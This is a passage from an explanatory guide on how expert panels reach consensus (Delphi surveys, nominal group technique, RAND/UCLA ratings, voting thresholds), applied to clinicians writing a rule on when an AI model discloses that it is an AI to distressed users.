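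Both groups' lists of critical items also grew, from 58 to 70 in one group and from 53 to 66 in the other, although the purpose was to find a short list. Chalmers and colleagues suggest that participants may have tried so hard to agree that they forgot to narrow the list. A panel on AI behaviour could make the same mistake and give the model a very long specification by approving 40 rules that nobody opposes. The instructions for each round should therefore tell participants that a low rating is useful.

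### When influence helps

For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. When they saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become more accurate.

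Simon Farrell (2011) replied, using the same data, that the individual students had become more accurate. Both findings can be true because, if everyone moves towards the average, most people end up closer to the truth while the average stays the same. Individual accuracy may be the relevant measure for one doctor seeking advice. But a panel contributes a single collective result to the specification, so Lorenz's finding is more worrying for a facilitator.

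In an online experiment with 1,360 participants, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017, *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*) found conditions in which the group's average did improve. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of a few others, and all members had equal influence. In others, everyone saw one central person's answer. The equal groups became more accurate because people who were close to the truth tended to revise their answers less and pulled the others towards them. In the other groups, the result depended on whether the central person pulled the average in the right direction.

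A Delphi summary gives every member the same weight, so it resembles the equal groups. That advantage disappears if the comments reveal which rating is the professor's. The mechanism also works only if the stubborn members are the well-informed ones. This is plausible when people are estimating a quantity they know something about. But a clinician may hold out on the disclosure rule because, for example, she has already taken a public position or fears losing clients to chatbots, and then her persistence is no sign that she is right.

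### Three ways to converge

Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that opinions usually converge markedly from one round to the next. This may be because members learn something from the reasons given or from thinking again, because they conform to avoid the discomfort of standing apart, or because the people who disagree stop answering.

When members drop out of a small panel, the result can change a great deal. Suppose the two clinicians who gave the disclosure rule a 2 don't return the second questionnaire, and nobody else changes a rating. The remaining ratings are 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median rises from 6 to 8, and the share of ratings from 1 to 3 falls from 33 to 14 per cent. In the surveys by Brookes and colleagues, an item stayed in only if at least 70 per cent rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent rated it 1 to 3. The disclosure rule would now meet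 the second condition, but only because two members left.

Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with minority opinions were more likely to drop out. This is plausible, since each round shows them again that they are outnumbered. In the survey by Chalmers and colleagues, only 123 of the 272 people who began answered the second round, though some of the others may have opened the first questionnaire only out of curiosity. The analysis included only people who took part in both rounds, so dropout can't explain the longer lists of critical items.

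A facilitator should do the same and compare the first and second ratings of the people who stayed. For each rule, she should also compare the first ratings of those who left with those of the people who stayed. In MacLennan and colleagues' survey, the people who left had given an average score of 6.0, against 5.8 for those who stayed, which is reassuring about the survey as a whole. But an average over 79 items could hide strong dissent on one of them. If a clinician leaves after giving the disclosure rule a 2, the facilitator should report that rating beside the final result and ask the clinician why she left.

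Conformity and learning are harder to tell apart. One method is to ask people why they changed their scores. In the prostate survey, 146 participants changed at least one score, and 110 of them gave a reason. Having had time to reflect was mentioned by 51 per cent, and other people's scores by 33 per cent. Conformity may be more common than that, because people don't always notice it and may be reluctant to report it. But people can also learn from other people's scores. If eight experienced colleagues think a notice is harmless, their opinion is some evidence that it is. A useful log therefore records which reason changed the member's mind, and lists "most people disagreed with me" as a separate answer.

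Another method is to give some people no feedback. If their ratings converge as much as everyone else's, the cause is probably reflection or some feature of the questionnaire. None of the three health teams included such a group, so their trials can't show how much people would have moved without feedback. A panel of nine is too small to divide, but a developer who surveys several dozen clinicians before the panel meets could randomly assign them to receive no feedback, medians alone, or ratings with reasons. If only those who see medians move to the middle, conformity is the most likely explanation. The comparison should include all the ratings in each group, because people who start at the extremes tend to move inwards on a second try even when nothing has influenced them, in some cases because they misjudged the scale the first time.

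### Delphi without rounds

Web software lets organisers drop the separate rounds. In real-time Delphi, which Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described in 2006, members log in whenever they like over a fixed period. They see the group's current median, the spread and the reasons given so far, and can change their own answers as often as they wish. The software may flag an answer that lies far from the others and prompt the member to explain it. The organiser closes the questionnaire when enough people have answered. Tobias Gnatzy and colleagues (2011) compared this version with conventional rounds and found broadly similar results. Some researchers have also begun to replace the experts with language models.

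Running a Delphi online in real time saves a lot of time, since an ordinary Delphi can take months. It also lets members reply to an argument on the day someone posts it. But if members can see the group's answers before giving their own, the last person to log in to a panel of nine sees eight opinions, while the first sees none. The early answers can then anchor the later ones, and the panel never has a complete set of independent judgements. Hiding all results until every member has entered a first rating and a reason prevents this. The software can then log each change and what the member had just read, which gives better evidence about learning than a paper questionnaire does.

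Anonymity is also weaker when the display updates in real time. If a colleague mentions at lunch that she has just done the questionnaire, and a new rating of 9 appears at 12.40, her rating is no longer secret. Updating the display once a day would largely prevent this.

### What anonymity costs

Members of a Delphi panel can't easily question one another. When the clinician who gave a 3 writes that the notice pushes the crisis line further down, nobody can immediately ask whether putting the crisis line first would satisfy him. The question might settle his objection quickly, but it has to wait for the next round, and he may not answer it.

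Groups that are allowed to talk don't consistently do better than Delphi groups, so this drawback may not always be large. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, which includes discussion. Two studies found the nominal groups more accurate, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Perhaps the influence of persuasive speakers roughly cancels out the benefits of clarification. It may also be that almanac questions don't need much clarification, whereas a rule containing the word "distress" does.

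Anonymity also reduces accountability. A member who knows that colleagues can't tell which ratings are his can skim forty rules and give them all a 7. A member with shares in a rival therapy app can oppose a rule without having to defend her position. The facilitator can limit this by recording who gave each rating, without telling the other members, and by checking the ratings against the declarations of interest. But members have to trust the facilitator not to tell the developer who voted against its draft, so someone independent of the product team should hold the names.

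Written reasons are also often brief or missing. A clinician who would talk for five minutes about a patient she nearly lost may type only "could feel dismissive". In the prostate survey, only 55 per cent of the professionals who changed a score gave a reason, against 84 per cent of the patients. The facilitator then summarises the reasons, and a careless summary can make a strong objection look mild. The facilitator can require one sentence and one example with every rating, and let each member correct the summary of his own view before she circulates it. She can also pass on questions under a neutral label such as "member 4", though in a group of nine a few replies may reveal who member 4 is.

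## Running the meeting

In a meeting, members can right away ask questions that a Delphi survey would delay, such as whether putting the crisis line first would satisfy the clinician who gave the disclosure rule a 3. They can also discover that they have been rating different things. One member may have given the rule an 8 because she pictured a line of small print, while another gave it a 2 because he pictured a full opening sentence. Discussion also brings up new cases. If someone suggests a permanent notice on the screen, a clinician can point out that her patients talk to the assistant aloud and would never see it.

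These benefits seem to depend on members also doing some work privately. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* compared ways of getting research and marketing staff to plan new products together. Teams that combined private work with discussion reached consensus and a sense of joint commitment, while teams that only talked reached neither. The study included only nine teams, so the result is only suggestive.

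### The nominal group technique

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique at the University of Wisconsin in 1968, while studying how citizens could help plan community programmes. It is called "nominal" because the members are a group in name only during the writing and voting stages.

The facilitator starts with one open question, such as "What should the assistant tell a distressed user about itself, and when?" The timings below combine Van de Ven's description of the method with *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016).

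| Step | What the clinicians do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Silent writing | Each writes down ideas without talking | 10–20 minutes |
| Round robin | Each reads out one idea per turn, and the facilitator writes it up in the speaker's words, without discussion, until nobody has more | Up to 30 minutes |
| Clarification | The group takes each idea in turn, asks what it means and merges duplicates if everyone agrees | Up to 30 minutes |
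| Private vote | Each picks five ideas and gives five points to the best, four to the next and so on, and the facilitator adds up the points | About 10 minutes |

A member who has run out of ideas can pass and rejoin later if someone else's idea prompts a new one. During clarification, the facilitator should tell members that they can leave ideas they disagree with on the list and ignore them when they vote. Facilitators can easily underestimate how much time clarification needs. *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*, which describes how scientists who study fungal toxins used the technique, gives 15 to 25 ideas as a common target. With 20 ideas and 30 minutes, each idea gets 90 seconds, which is little time to agree on what a word like "distress" means. A panel can make this more manageable by asking a narrower question.

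McMillan and colleagues report a recommended maximum of seven people per group, though researchers have used groups of up to 14. A group of nine is manageable, but each round takes longer.

The points show which ideas members like best, but not whether the panel accepts any of them. If four clinicians each give "a notice in every reply" five points, it scores 20 and may come first, even if the other five clinicians think it harmful. McMillan and colleagues therefore recommend the nominal group technique for exploring ideas and Delphi for developing guidelines. A specification panel can use a nominal group to find candidate rules, then rate each one privately before adopting it.

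During the round robin, members can see who proposed each idea, which may discourage a trainee from speaking up when their supervisor is across the table. *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a 2025 study about older people who take many medicines, describes a way to avoid this. Participants typed their first thoughts into online workbooks under identification codes, and the organisers showed all the answers on screen without names. Participants gave their views aloud afterwards, but they voted anonymously and could add a reason when they voted no.

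### The 1974 comparison

Van de Ven and Delbecq tested their technique against Delphi and ordinary discussion in 1974. They formed 60 groups of seven at a large university in the American Midwest, 20 for each method, and asked each group to write a job description for the counsellors who supervised student housing. Each group included university staff, a counsellor and students who lived in the housing. The task had no known right answer and the result could affect the people writing it, so it resembled writing rules for an AI assistant more than answering almanac questions does.

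Stephenson (1978), in *An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique*, gives a detailed account of the results. Nominal groups produced significantly more ideas than discussion groups and about as many as Delphi groups. Their members were also more satisfied than the members of either. The costs differed too:

| | Ordinary discussion | Nominal group | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' hours per group | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
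| Cost per group | $11.00 | $11.50 | $22.00 |
| Hours per member | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Calendar time | Four evenings | Four evenings | Five months |

Web questionnaires have since removed much of Delphi's delay. Delphi also takes less of members' time, which may still matter to a developer who pays clinicians by the hour.

The method's inventors, who are not its ideal judges, evaluated it mainly by counting ideas. Their overall measure of effectiveness combined the number of ideas with members' satisfaction, but satisfaction accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in it. The extra ideas may also have come more from the silent writing than from what followed. In a 1969 experiment that Stephenson describes, Rotter and Portugal found that people who worked alone for a whole session produced the most solutions, those who spent half of it in a group produced fewer, and those who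 spent all of it in a group produced the fewest.

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide to quality. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, gave 324 students problems such as estimating how many dollar bills weigh a pound (490). Each student answered three times, either in a nominal group, in a Delphi group or alone. The nominal groups gave the least accurate answers, yet their members were the most positive about the method. These groups averaged their estimates instead of voting, so the result may not apply to the full technique. In an earlier experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, students estimated the likelihood that a person of a given height was male or female, and nominal groups were the most accurate. Given these mixed results, a facilitator can learn very little about the quality of a panel's rules from how much its members enjoyed the meeting.

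### When one member sways the rest

Suppose the nine clinicians' first private ratings of the disclosure rule, made before the meeting, were 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. A well-known psychiatrist who gave a 9 speaks first and says she strongly supports the rule. Each colleague then moves 40 per cent of the way from their own rating to hers, so a 2 becomes 2 + 0.4 × (9 − 2), or 4.8.

| | Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 |
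|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| After, rounded | 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The median has moved from "uncertain" to "appropriate" on the RAND/UCLA scale, and nobody openly objects any more, although nobody has given a new reason. If one of the clinicians who gave a 2 had spoken first and swayed the others as much, the ratings would have become 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6, with a median of 4. The same nine people with the same private opinions could therefore produce a median above or below the scale's midpoint, depending on who spoke first.

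The 40 per cent figure is an assumption. In Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer's (1997) experiments on advice, people typically moved 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards an adviser's view, and a famous colleague might have more influence. Even at 25 per cent, the lowest rating would rise to 3.75, so the opposition would still disappear.

Members often defer because they mistake confidence for competence. For *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff filmed small groups of students competing with other groups to solve mathematics problems. The students who spoke up most seemed the most competent to their teammates, whether or not their answers were right, so they didn't have to bully anyone to gain influence. On 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone had proposed. According to Anderson's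 summary, quoted in Management Issues' *survival of the loudest*, the most dominant quarter of students gave answers 63 per cent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 per cent, although the two were equally competent.

Everyone in those groups could check an answer by doing the sum, but a clinician's colleagues have no such check when she says confidently that users ignore repeated notices. They will judge her by how she sounds and by her credentials, which may be in another field. Boje and Murnighan saw students claim authority because they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank job.

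A facilitator can look for dominance in the timing of the ratings as well as in who talks most. Dominance is a likely explanation when most members move towards the first speaker's view and can't say which argument persuaded them. If they mention a fact she supplied, they may have learned something from her, and she may deserve her influence.

Giving more weight to the panel's best members can improve its estimates, but only if the panel identifies them correctly. Suppose one clinician's estimates have an error variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4, with independent errors. A simple average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better clinician alone. Giving her 80 per cent of the weight reduces it to 0.8, but giving 80 per cent to the less accurate clinician by mistake raises it to 2.6. Compared with equal weights, the wrong choice adds three times as much variance as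 the right choice removes, so equal weights are safer unless the panel has good evidence of who is more accurate.

People seem to lean towards giving everyone's opinion equal weight, even when they have good evidence that some people judge better than others. Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making across Cultures*, had pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China judge faint images and settle their disagreements. The better judges gave their partners too much weight and the worse judges gave theirs too little, even when the researchers showed the pairs how well each person was doing or paid them for accuracy. The panel has no running score for predictions about distressed users, so it should keep equal weights unless it can test its members on questions with known answers.

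### When only one member knows

Members can also fail to pool what they know. For example, all nine clinicians might know that people forget they are talking to an AI, while only one knows that callers to her crisis line hung up sooner after the line introduced a scripted notice. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that someone mentions the shared fact is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.7⁹), but the chance that her fact comes up is only 30 per cent. Even if she mentions it, the others may give it less attention because none of them can confirm it.

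In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that a group can miss the best option even when its members together have the information to identify it. Four-person groups of students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every member read everything about the candidates, 83 per cent of groups chose him. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of his good qualities, and another candidate's strengths were easier to see. The members still had all the information between them, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

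Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the information that only one member had. Groups that met face to face did no better than groups that communicated by computer, which is useful for panels that can only meet by video.

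Doctors make the same mistake. James Larson and colleagues (1996) showed teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student slightly different videos of the same patient. The teams were more likely to discuss symptoms everyone had seen, and discussed them earlier.

Experimenters design a hidden profile so that the shared facts favor the wrong answer. The eightfold difference means that a panel chosen for its variety can waste that variety by talking about what everyone learned in training. It doesn't mean that panels usually get things wrong, because nobody knows how often the shared facts mislead a real panel. One sign of wasted variety is that members keep agreeing with the facts others raise and rarely say "I didn't know that".

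The facilitator can bring out private knowledge by first asking each member to report one relevant experience that colleagues probably haven't had. She can also tell the group who has worked where. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one of the suspects. The groups discussed more of these clues when members knew who had extra clues about which suspect.

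Members should discuss the facts before they see one another's ratings. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. This is a problem for the RAND/UCLA method, in which members start the discussion with everyone's ratings in front of them. A facilitator who has collected ratings online could first circulate the members' reasons, and show the ratings only after members have questioned one another about what they know.

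### Groupthink and its critics

Members of a group can also keep their doubts to themselves when no one dominates the discussion. Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), using cases such as the American decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had doubts about the plan and later blamed himself for not raising them in the meetings.

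Janis's main condition for groupthink is a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader promotes a favourite option, or it has no set procedure for examining alternatives. Stress adds to the risk, especially after a recent failure or when nobody can see a better option than the leader's. A panel that a developer convenes in a hurry after a user's death could meet several of these conditions.

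Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume that their cause is morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their own doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who disagrees and take silence for agreement. Some also act as "mindguards", protecting the group from unwelcome information, for example by telling a doubter privately that the matter is closed.

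Experiments have supported parts of this theory better than the whole. Matie Flowers (1977) had student teams work through a school's personnel problem under leaders she had trained to be either open or closed. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members already knew one another made no difference. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that teams considered fewer options when the leader stated a preference early. In her study, the less cohesive teams held back more of their doubts. Janis predicted the reverse, but people may find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. Feng and colleagues' polite PolicyPad groups, who rarely challenged one another, were mostly working with new collaborators. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) found that cohesive groups made worse decisions, but only when they also faced a threat to their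 self-image.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reviewed the research on groupthink and argued that the theory was more popular than the evidence justified. Much of that evidence came from researchers who had picked famous disasters and then looked back for symptoms, so they would have missed cohesive, confident groups that decided well. Most experiments had tested only one or two of the conditions, and the symptoms didn't reliably appear together, as they should if groupthink were a single syndrome. Defenders can fairly reply that students who meet in a laboratory for an hour with nothing at stake can't reproduce the loyalties of a president's inner circle, but the theory then depends on the case studies.

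The term "groupthink" is also easy to apply too widely. Boje and Murnighan suspected it because members of their nominal and Delphi groups became more confident without becoming more accurate. But the Delphi members sat behind partitions and never spoke to one another. Confidence also rose among the students who worked alone, so at least part of the increase must have had another cause, such as familiarity with the question.

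A facilitator can check for the components of groupthink one at a time without deciding whether it exists as a syndrome. If members raise three objections in their private ratings and none in the discussion, they are holding back, whatever the cause. This comparison requires private ratings from before the meeting, and it misses doubts that members also left out of the questionnaire.

### Which remedies have evidence

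The easiest remedy is for senior members to speak last. The experiments by Flowers and Leana support this fairly directly, because in both, the discussion narrowed when the leader stated a preference early. The psychiatrist in the example could still give her reasons, but only after her colleagues had given theirs. She could also stay out of the first half hour, though the panel would then lose her expert answers to questions of fact.

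The evidence for speaking in turn is weaker. Stephenson describes a study by Chung and Ferris in which 12 graduate students wrote their own analyses of two business cases before discussing them. Two of the six quietest students were among the strongest performers, but the group didn't use their ideas and reached a poorer decision than some members had reached alone. Taking turns would at least have let the group hear those ideas. It doesn't make anyone listen, though, and members who speak late in a round have already heard everyone else, so the facilitator should start each round with a different person.

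Splitting the panel into subgroups looks promising for questions of fact. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging all the individual answers. Discussion helped within each group, and keeping the groups separate stopped one group's mistakes from spreading to the others. Nine clinicians make only two small groups, so the panel can expect less benefit. Still, if both groups independently answer "early in the conversation, and again if the user seems confused", that is better evidence than the same answer from one group of nine.

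A facilitator can assign someone to be a devil's advocate and argue against the proposal. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled the experiments and found that this led to better decisions than giving people a single expert recommendation that nobody challenged. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), found that groups produced more and better solutions with a real dissenter than with an assigned devil's advocate. The assigned advocate did less well even when the others knew she believed what she was arguing. Perhaps people feel no need to rethink their position for someone playing a part, or they are satisfied that appointing her shows they are open-minded.

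The panel shouldn't assign someone to argue against a rule if three of its members already dislike it. The facilitator knows about them from the private ratings, but calling on them by name would break their anonymity. She can instead read out their written reasons and ask the whole group what would have to be true for each one to be right, so that a dissenter can join in without revealing her rating. If every private rating is favourable, she can invite an outsider who opposes the rule, and assign someone to argue against it only if she can't find one.

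The panel can also imagine that the rule has failed. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions at work, calls this a premortem. The facilitator might say, "It is a year from now, and this rule has done serious harm. Write down what happened." One clinician might write that users learned to hide their distress to avoid the notice, and another that the model began adding the notice to bedtime stories. Nobody looks disloyal for finding fault, because everyone has been told to do it.

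Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The experiment didn't test whether the reasons were correct, so it doesn't show that imagined hindsight makes people about 30 per cent better at predicting causes, although writers on management often cite it as proof of that. In a study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), students who imagined that a plan for a flu epidemic had failed lost more confidence in it than students who listed its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than they had thought. A premortem takes ten minutes, though, and a specification panel can turn each imagined failure into a case and run it on the test model, which most groups of planners can't do.

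A facilitator who has time for only two of these should ask senior members to speak last and make sure the group properly considers the existing dissenters' reasons. None of the experiments involved experts writing rules for an AI model, and most involved students.

### The facilitator's own influence

Facilitators have a good deal of power, although they are supposed to have no opinion. They word the question, decide which idea the group discusses first and choose when to move on. If a clinician says "I'd want some kind of reminder" and the facilitator writes "reminder in every reply" on the board, she has changed the proposal, and the clinician may be too polite to correct her.

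The discussion a facilitator allows can change the vote. In *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, Burton (1987) had 28 students suggest ways to improve campus parking, vote on them, discuss them, and vote again. Burton had secretly asked two students to criticise two middling ideas, which fell from fifth and sixth place to eighth and ninth. Across all the ideas, each minute of favourable discussion was associated with a gain of about 3.1 points in the second vote, and each minute of criticism with a loss of about 4.7.

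This was a single experiment with two test ideas, and the per-minute figures don't show that criticism caused ideas to lose votes, because bad ideas attract criticism and would probably lose votes anyway. The planted critics may also have made good points. Burton suggests that dropping the discussion might be best, but then a panel would have no way to learn that a popular rule has a serious flaw. He also recognizes that a facilitator who tries to limit criticism has to judge which criticism is worth hearing.

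McMillan and colleagues say that the facilitator should not direct members during clarification, while *Using a Nominal Group Technique to Develop a Science Communication Curriculum* says that she must be an expert in the subject. Expertise in suicide risk, for example, can help her see why an objection matters, but it will also make it hard for her not to answer it. One solution is to have a neutral facilitator run the meeting, with a clinician beside her who answers factual questions when asked and doesn't vote.

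A facilitator's employer matters more than her expertise. In the OpenAI workshops of 2024, each session had a facilitator from either the company or the research team. Such a facilitator understands the product and can say at once whether a rule is feasible. But she may unintentionally give a little more time to the rules her colleagues would find easy to adopt, and the members may notice what pleases her.

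A script reduces this influence, and the organisers of the medicines study used one for the whole meeting. It can fix the question, the order of the ideas (drawn by lot) and the time for each. The facilitator should read each idea back to its author before moving on. If she has to offer her own ideas, she should wait until everyone else has finished, as the moderators did in the fungal-toxin meetings. Burton's experiment also suggests having someone with a stopwatch record how many minutes the panel spends arguing for and against each proposal. If the panel has spent twenty minutes on a notice in every reply and two on a permanent notice on the screen, the facilitator can reopen the discussion before anyone votes.

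## Voting and deciding what counts as agreement

The disclosure rule received six votes, which fell short of the panel's threshold of seven but would have met a two-thirds threshold. Changing the form of the ballot, the threshold or the formula for measuring disagreement can change the result even when everyone's opinion stays the same.

### The ballot

A show of hands is quick, and everyone can see who objects and ask why. But a trainee can see how her supervisor votes before she raises her own hand. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer aloud. The participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. Clinicians voting on a rule have less clear evidence than people looking at lines, so they may be easier to sway.

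A secret ballot removes the pressure to agree with colleagues, but it also lets members oppose a rule without explaining themselves. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration use a compromise. Members vote simultaneously by pressing buttons, and the committee then displays the votes with names and asks for reasons. Members cannot copy each other's votes, but a trainee still knows that her supervisor will see hers. If some members of a panel report to others, the panel should therefore keep names secret and ask for a written reason with each vote.

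The form of the question matters too. Suppose the clinicians compare three rules about the notice:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | In every reply | Early, then if the user seems confused | Only if the user asks |
| 3 | Only if the user asks | Early, then if the user seems confused | In every reply |
| 2 | Early, then if the user seems confused | Only if the user asks | In every reply |

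If each of the nine members picks one rule, "in every reply" wins with four votes, although the other five members like it least. If they rank the rules, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, the compromise, "early, then if the user seems confused", wins with 11 points and the others get eight each. In an approval vote, members tick every rule they can accept. If everyone ticks their top two, all nine tick the compromise. But if the four who prefer "in every reply" tick only that, the compromise drops to five ticks and ties with "only if the user asks".

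A yes/no vote on a single rule doesn't show how strongly people feel. The six who voted for the disclosure rule had privately rated it 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9 out of 9, so two of them were lukewarm. Ratings show this, although one member's 7 may mean the same as another's 9. It makes sense to use ranking or approval voting to choose between rival wordings, and private ratings to decide whether the winner is good enough to adopt.

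### Setting the threshold

A panel has to choose its threshold for agreement before it votes. On a panel of nine, each vote is worth about 11 percentage points, so a threshold of two-thirds requires six votes, 70 or 75 per cent requires seven, and 80 per cent requires eight. If six members vote for a rule and the threshold is still undecided, a supporter can describe two-thirds as broad support, an opponent can point out that many panels require 75 per cent, and both will sound reasonable.

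Many researchers don't report deciding in advance what will count as agreement. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was percentage agreement, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. Researchers declared consensus in 86 of the studies, but they had specified a threshold in advance in only 42 of those.

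A newer review suggests that reporting is still poor. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, analysed 287 studies from 2018 to 2021, after excluding 194 because it was unclear whether they were proper Delphi studies or how they had determined consensus. In 81 per cent of the 287, consensus meant percentage agreement, usually with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80 per cent. The cut-offs ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, and the median was again 75. The researchers had clearly set their definition of consensus in advance in only 36 per cent of the studies. In 3 per cent they had set it afterwards, and in the other 61 per cent the timing was unclear. Some researchers in that last group may have set it in advance without reporting it, but readers can't check.

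The 75 per cent threshold is a popular convention, and these reviews don't show that it separates good recommendations from bad ones. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites Grant and colleagues' argument that researchers can shift their conclusions dramatically by changing how they measure consensus. Their remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before collecting data. A specification panel could do this by sending its ballot, scale and threshold to someone outside the project before the first vote.

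The plan has to specify the rating scale as well as the percentage needed for consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison by Lange and colleagues in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, with the same 75 per cent cut-off. The scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement, so a researcher who reports only "75 per cent" leaves out details that affect the result.

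Some panels also limit how much opposition is allowed. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* describes a rule that more than 80 per cent must agree and fewer than 10 per cent may strongly disagree, so that researchers don't declare consensus over substantial expert opposition. The rule is sensible for a large survey, but on a panel of nine it would let any member block consensus by strongly disagreeing, because one vote is about 11 per cent. Panels that borrow a threshold should therefore first work out how many votes it represents.

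A panel can also use more outcomes than "passed" and "failed". *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026) passed statements with at least 85 per cent agreement, sent those between 70 and 85 per cent to another round, and reported the remaining disagreements as areas of divergence. With nine clinicians, eight votes would pass a rule and seven would send it to another round. The panel would record the disclosure rule, which got six votes, as a split in professional opinion, which is more useful to a developer than leaving the disagreement out.

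If the panel votes again, the facilitator should avoid announcing that a rule is one vote short. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which people were more likely to move towards the group's opinion after learning that agreement was above 75 per cent. Below that level, some seemed to vote against the majority deliberately. Members who know that one vote will decide the result may also start voting for the result they want announced instead of judging the rule.

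### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers developed the RAND/UCLA method in the 1980s for medical procedures that trials had not tested, or not in enough detail for particular patients. Before panel members give their first private ratings, the organisers send them a review of the evidence and definitions of the terms in the patient descriptions.

According to Fitch and colleagues, the second round is there to separate real clinical disagreement from differences caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. The moderator of this meeting doesn't try to make panel members agree. If members were picturing different patients, the panel can split the description and rate each part. The moderator shouldn't split it too quickly, because members sometimes find after more discussion that the distinction wouldn't change their ratings.

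A 5 on the scale from 1 (mostly harm) to 9 (mostly benefit) can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the member can't judge. Members leave cost out of their ratings because policymakers can consider it later. A panel on AI behaviour could likewise rate a rule's effects on users and leave the engineering cost to the developer.

The median then places the item in one of three bands:

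- **1–3:** inappropriate
- **4–6:** uncertain
- **7–9:** appropriate

An item also counts as uncertain, whatever its median, if the ratings meet the test for disagreement. If the panel has an even number of members, the median can fall between two bands. Most organisers round a median of 6.5 up to "appropriate", which favours doctors' freedom to act, but they can also treat it as uncertain.

"Appropriate" is a weaker judgement than "necessary". A procedure is appropriate if its benefits sufficiently outweigh its harms, but it is necessary only if it would be wrong not to offer it. Panels rate necessity in a separate round. The disclosure rule is a requirement, so a median of 7 for appropriateness would show only that the notice is worth giving. The facilitator would also have to ask the panel whether leaving it out of a reply would be wrong.

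Under the classic test, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate an item from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The clinicians' private ratings, collected before anyone spoke, were 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Three are in the bottom band and four in the top, so the panel disagreed. RAND researchers had tried other definitions before settling on this one. Under one of the strictest, ratings counted as disagreement only if one member gave a 1 and another a 9. The clinicians' ratings would not have met that definition because nobody gave a 1.

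The classic test uses thresholds that depend on panel size, such as four members at each end of the scale for a panel of 12. It also treats ratings of 6 and 7 very differently. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a second test, which uses the spread of the ratings and works for a panel of any size.

The test starts with the 30th and 70th percentiles, which mark off roughly the middle 40 per cent of the ratings. The distance between them is the interpercentile range, or IPR. The asymmetry index, AI, is the distance between the midpoint of that range and 5, the centre of the scale. The panel disagrees if:

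IPR > 2.35 + 1.5 × AI

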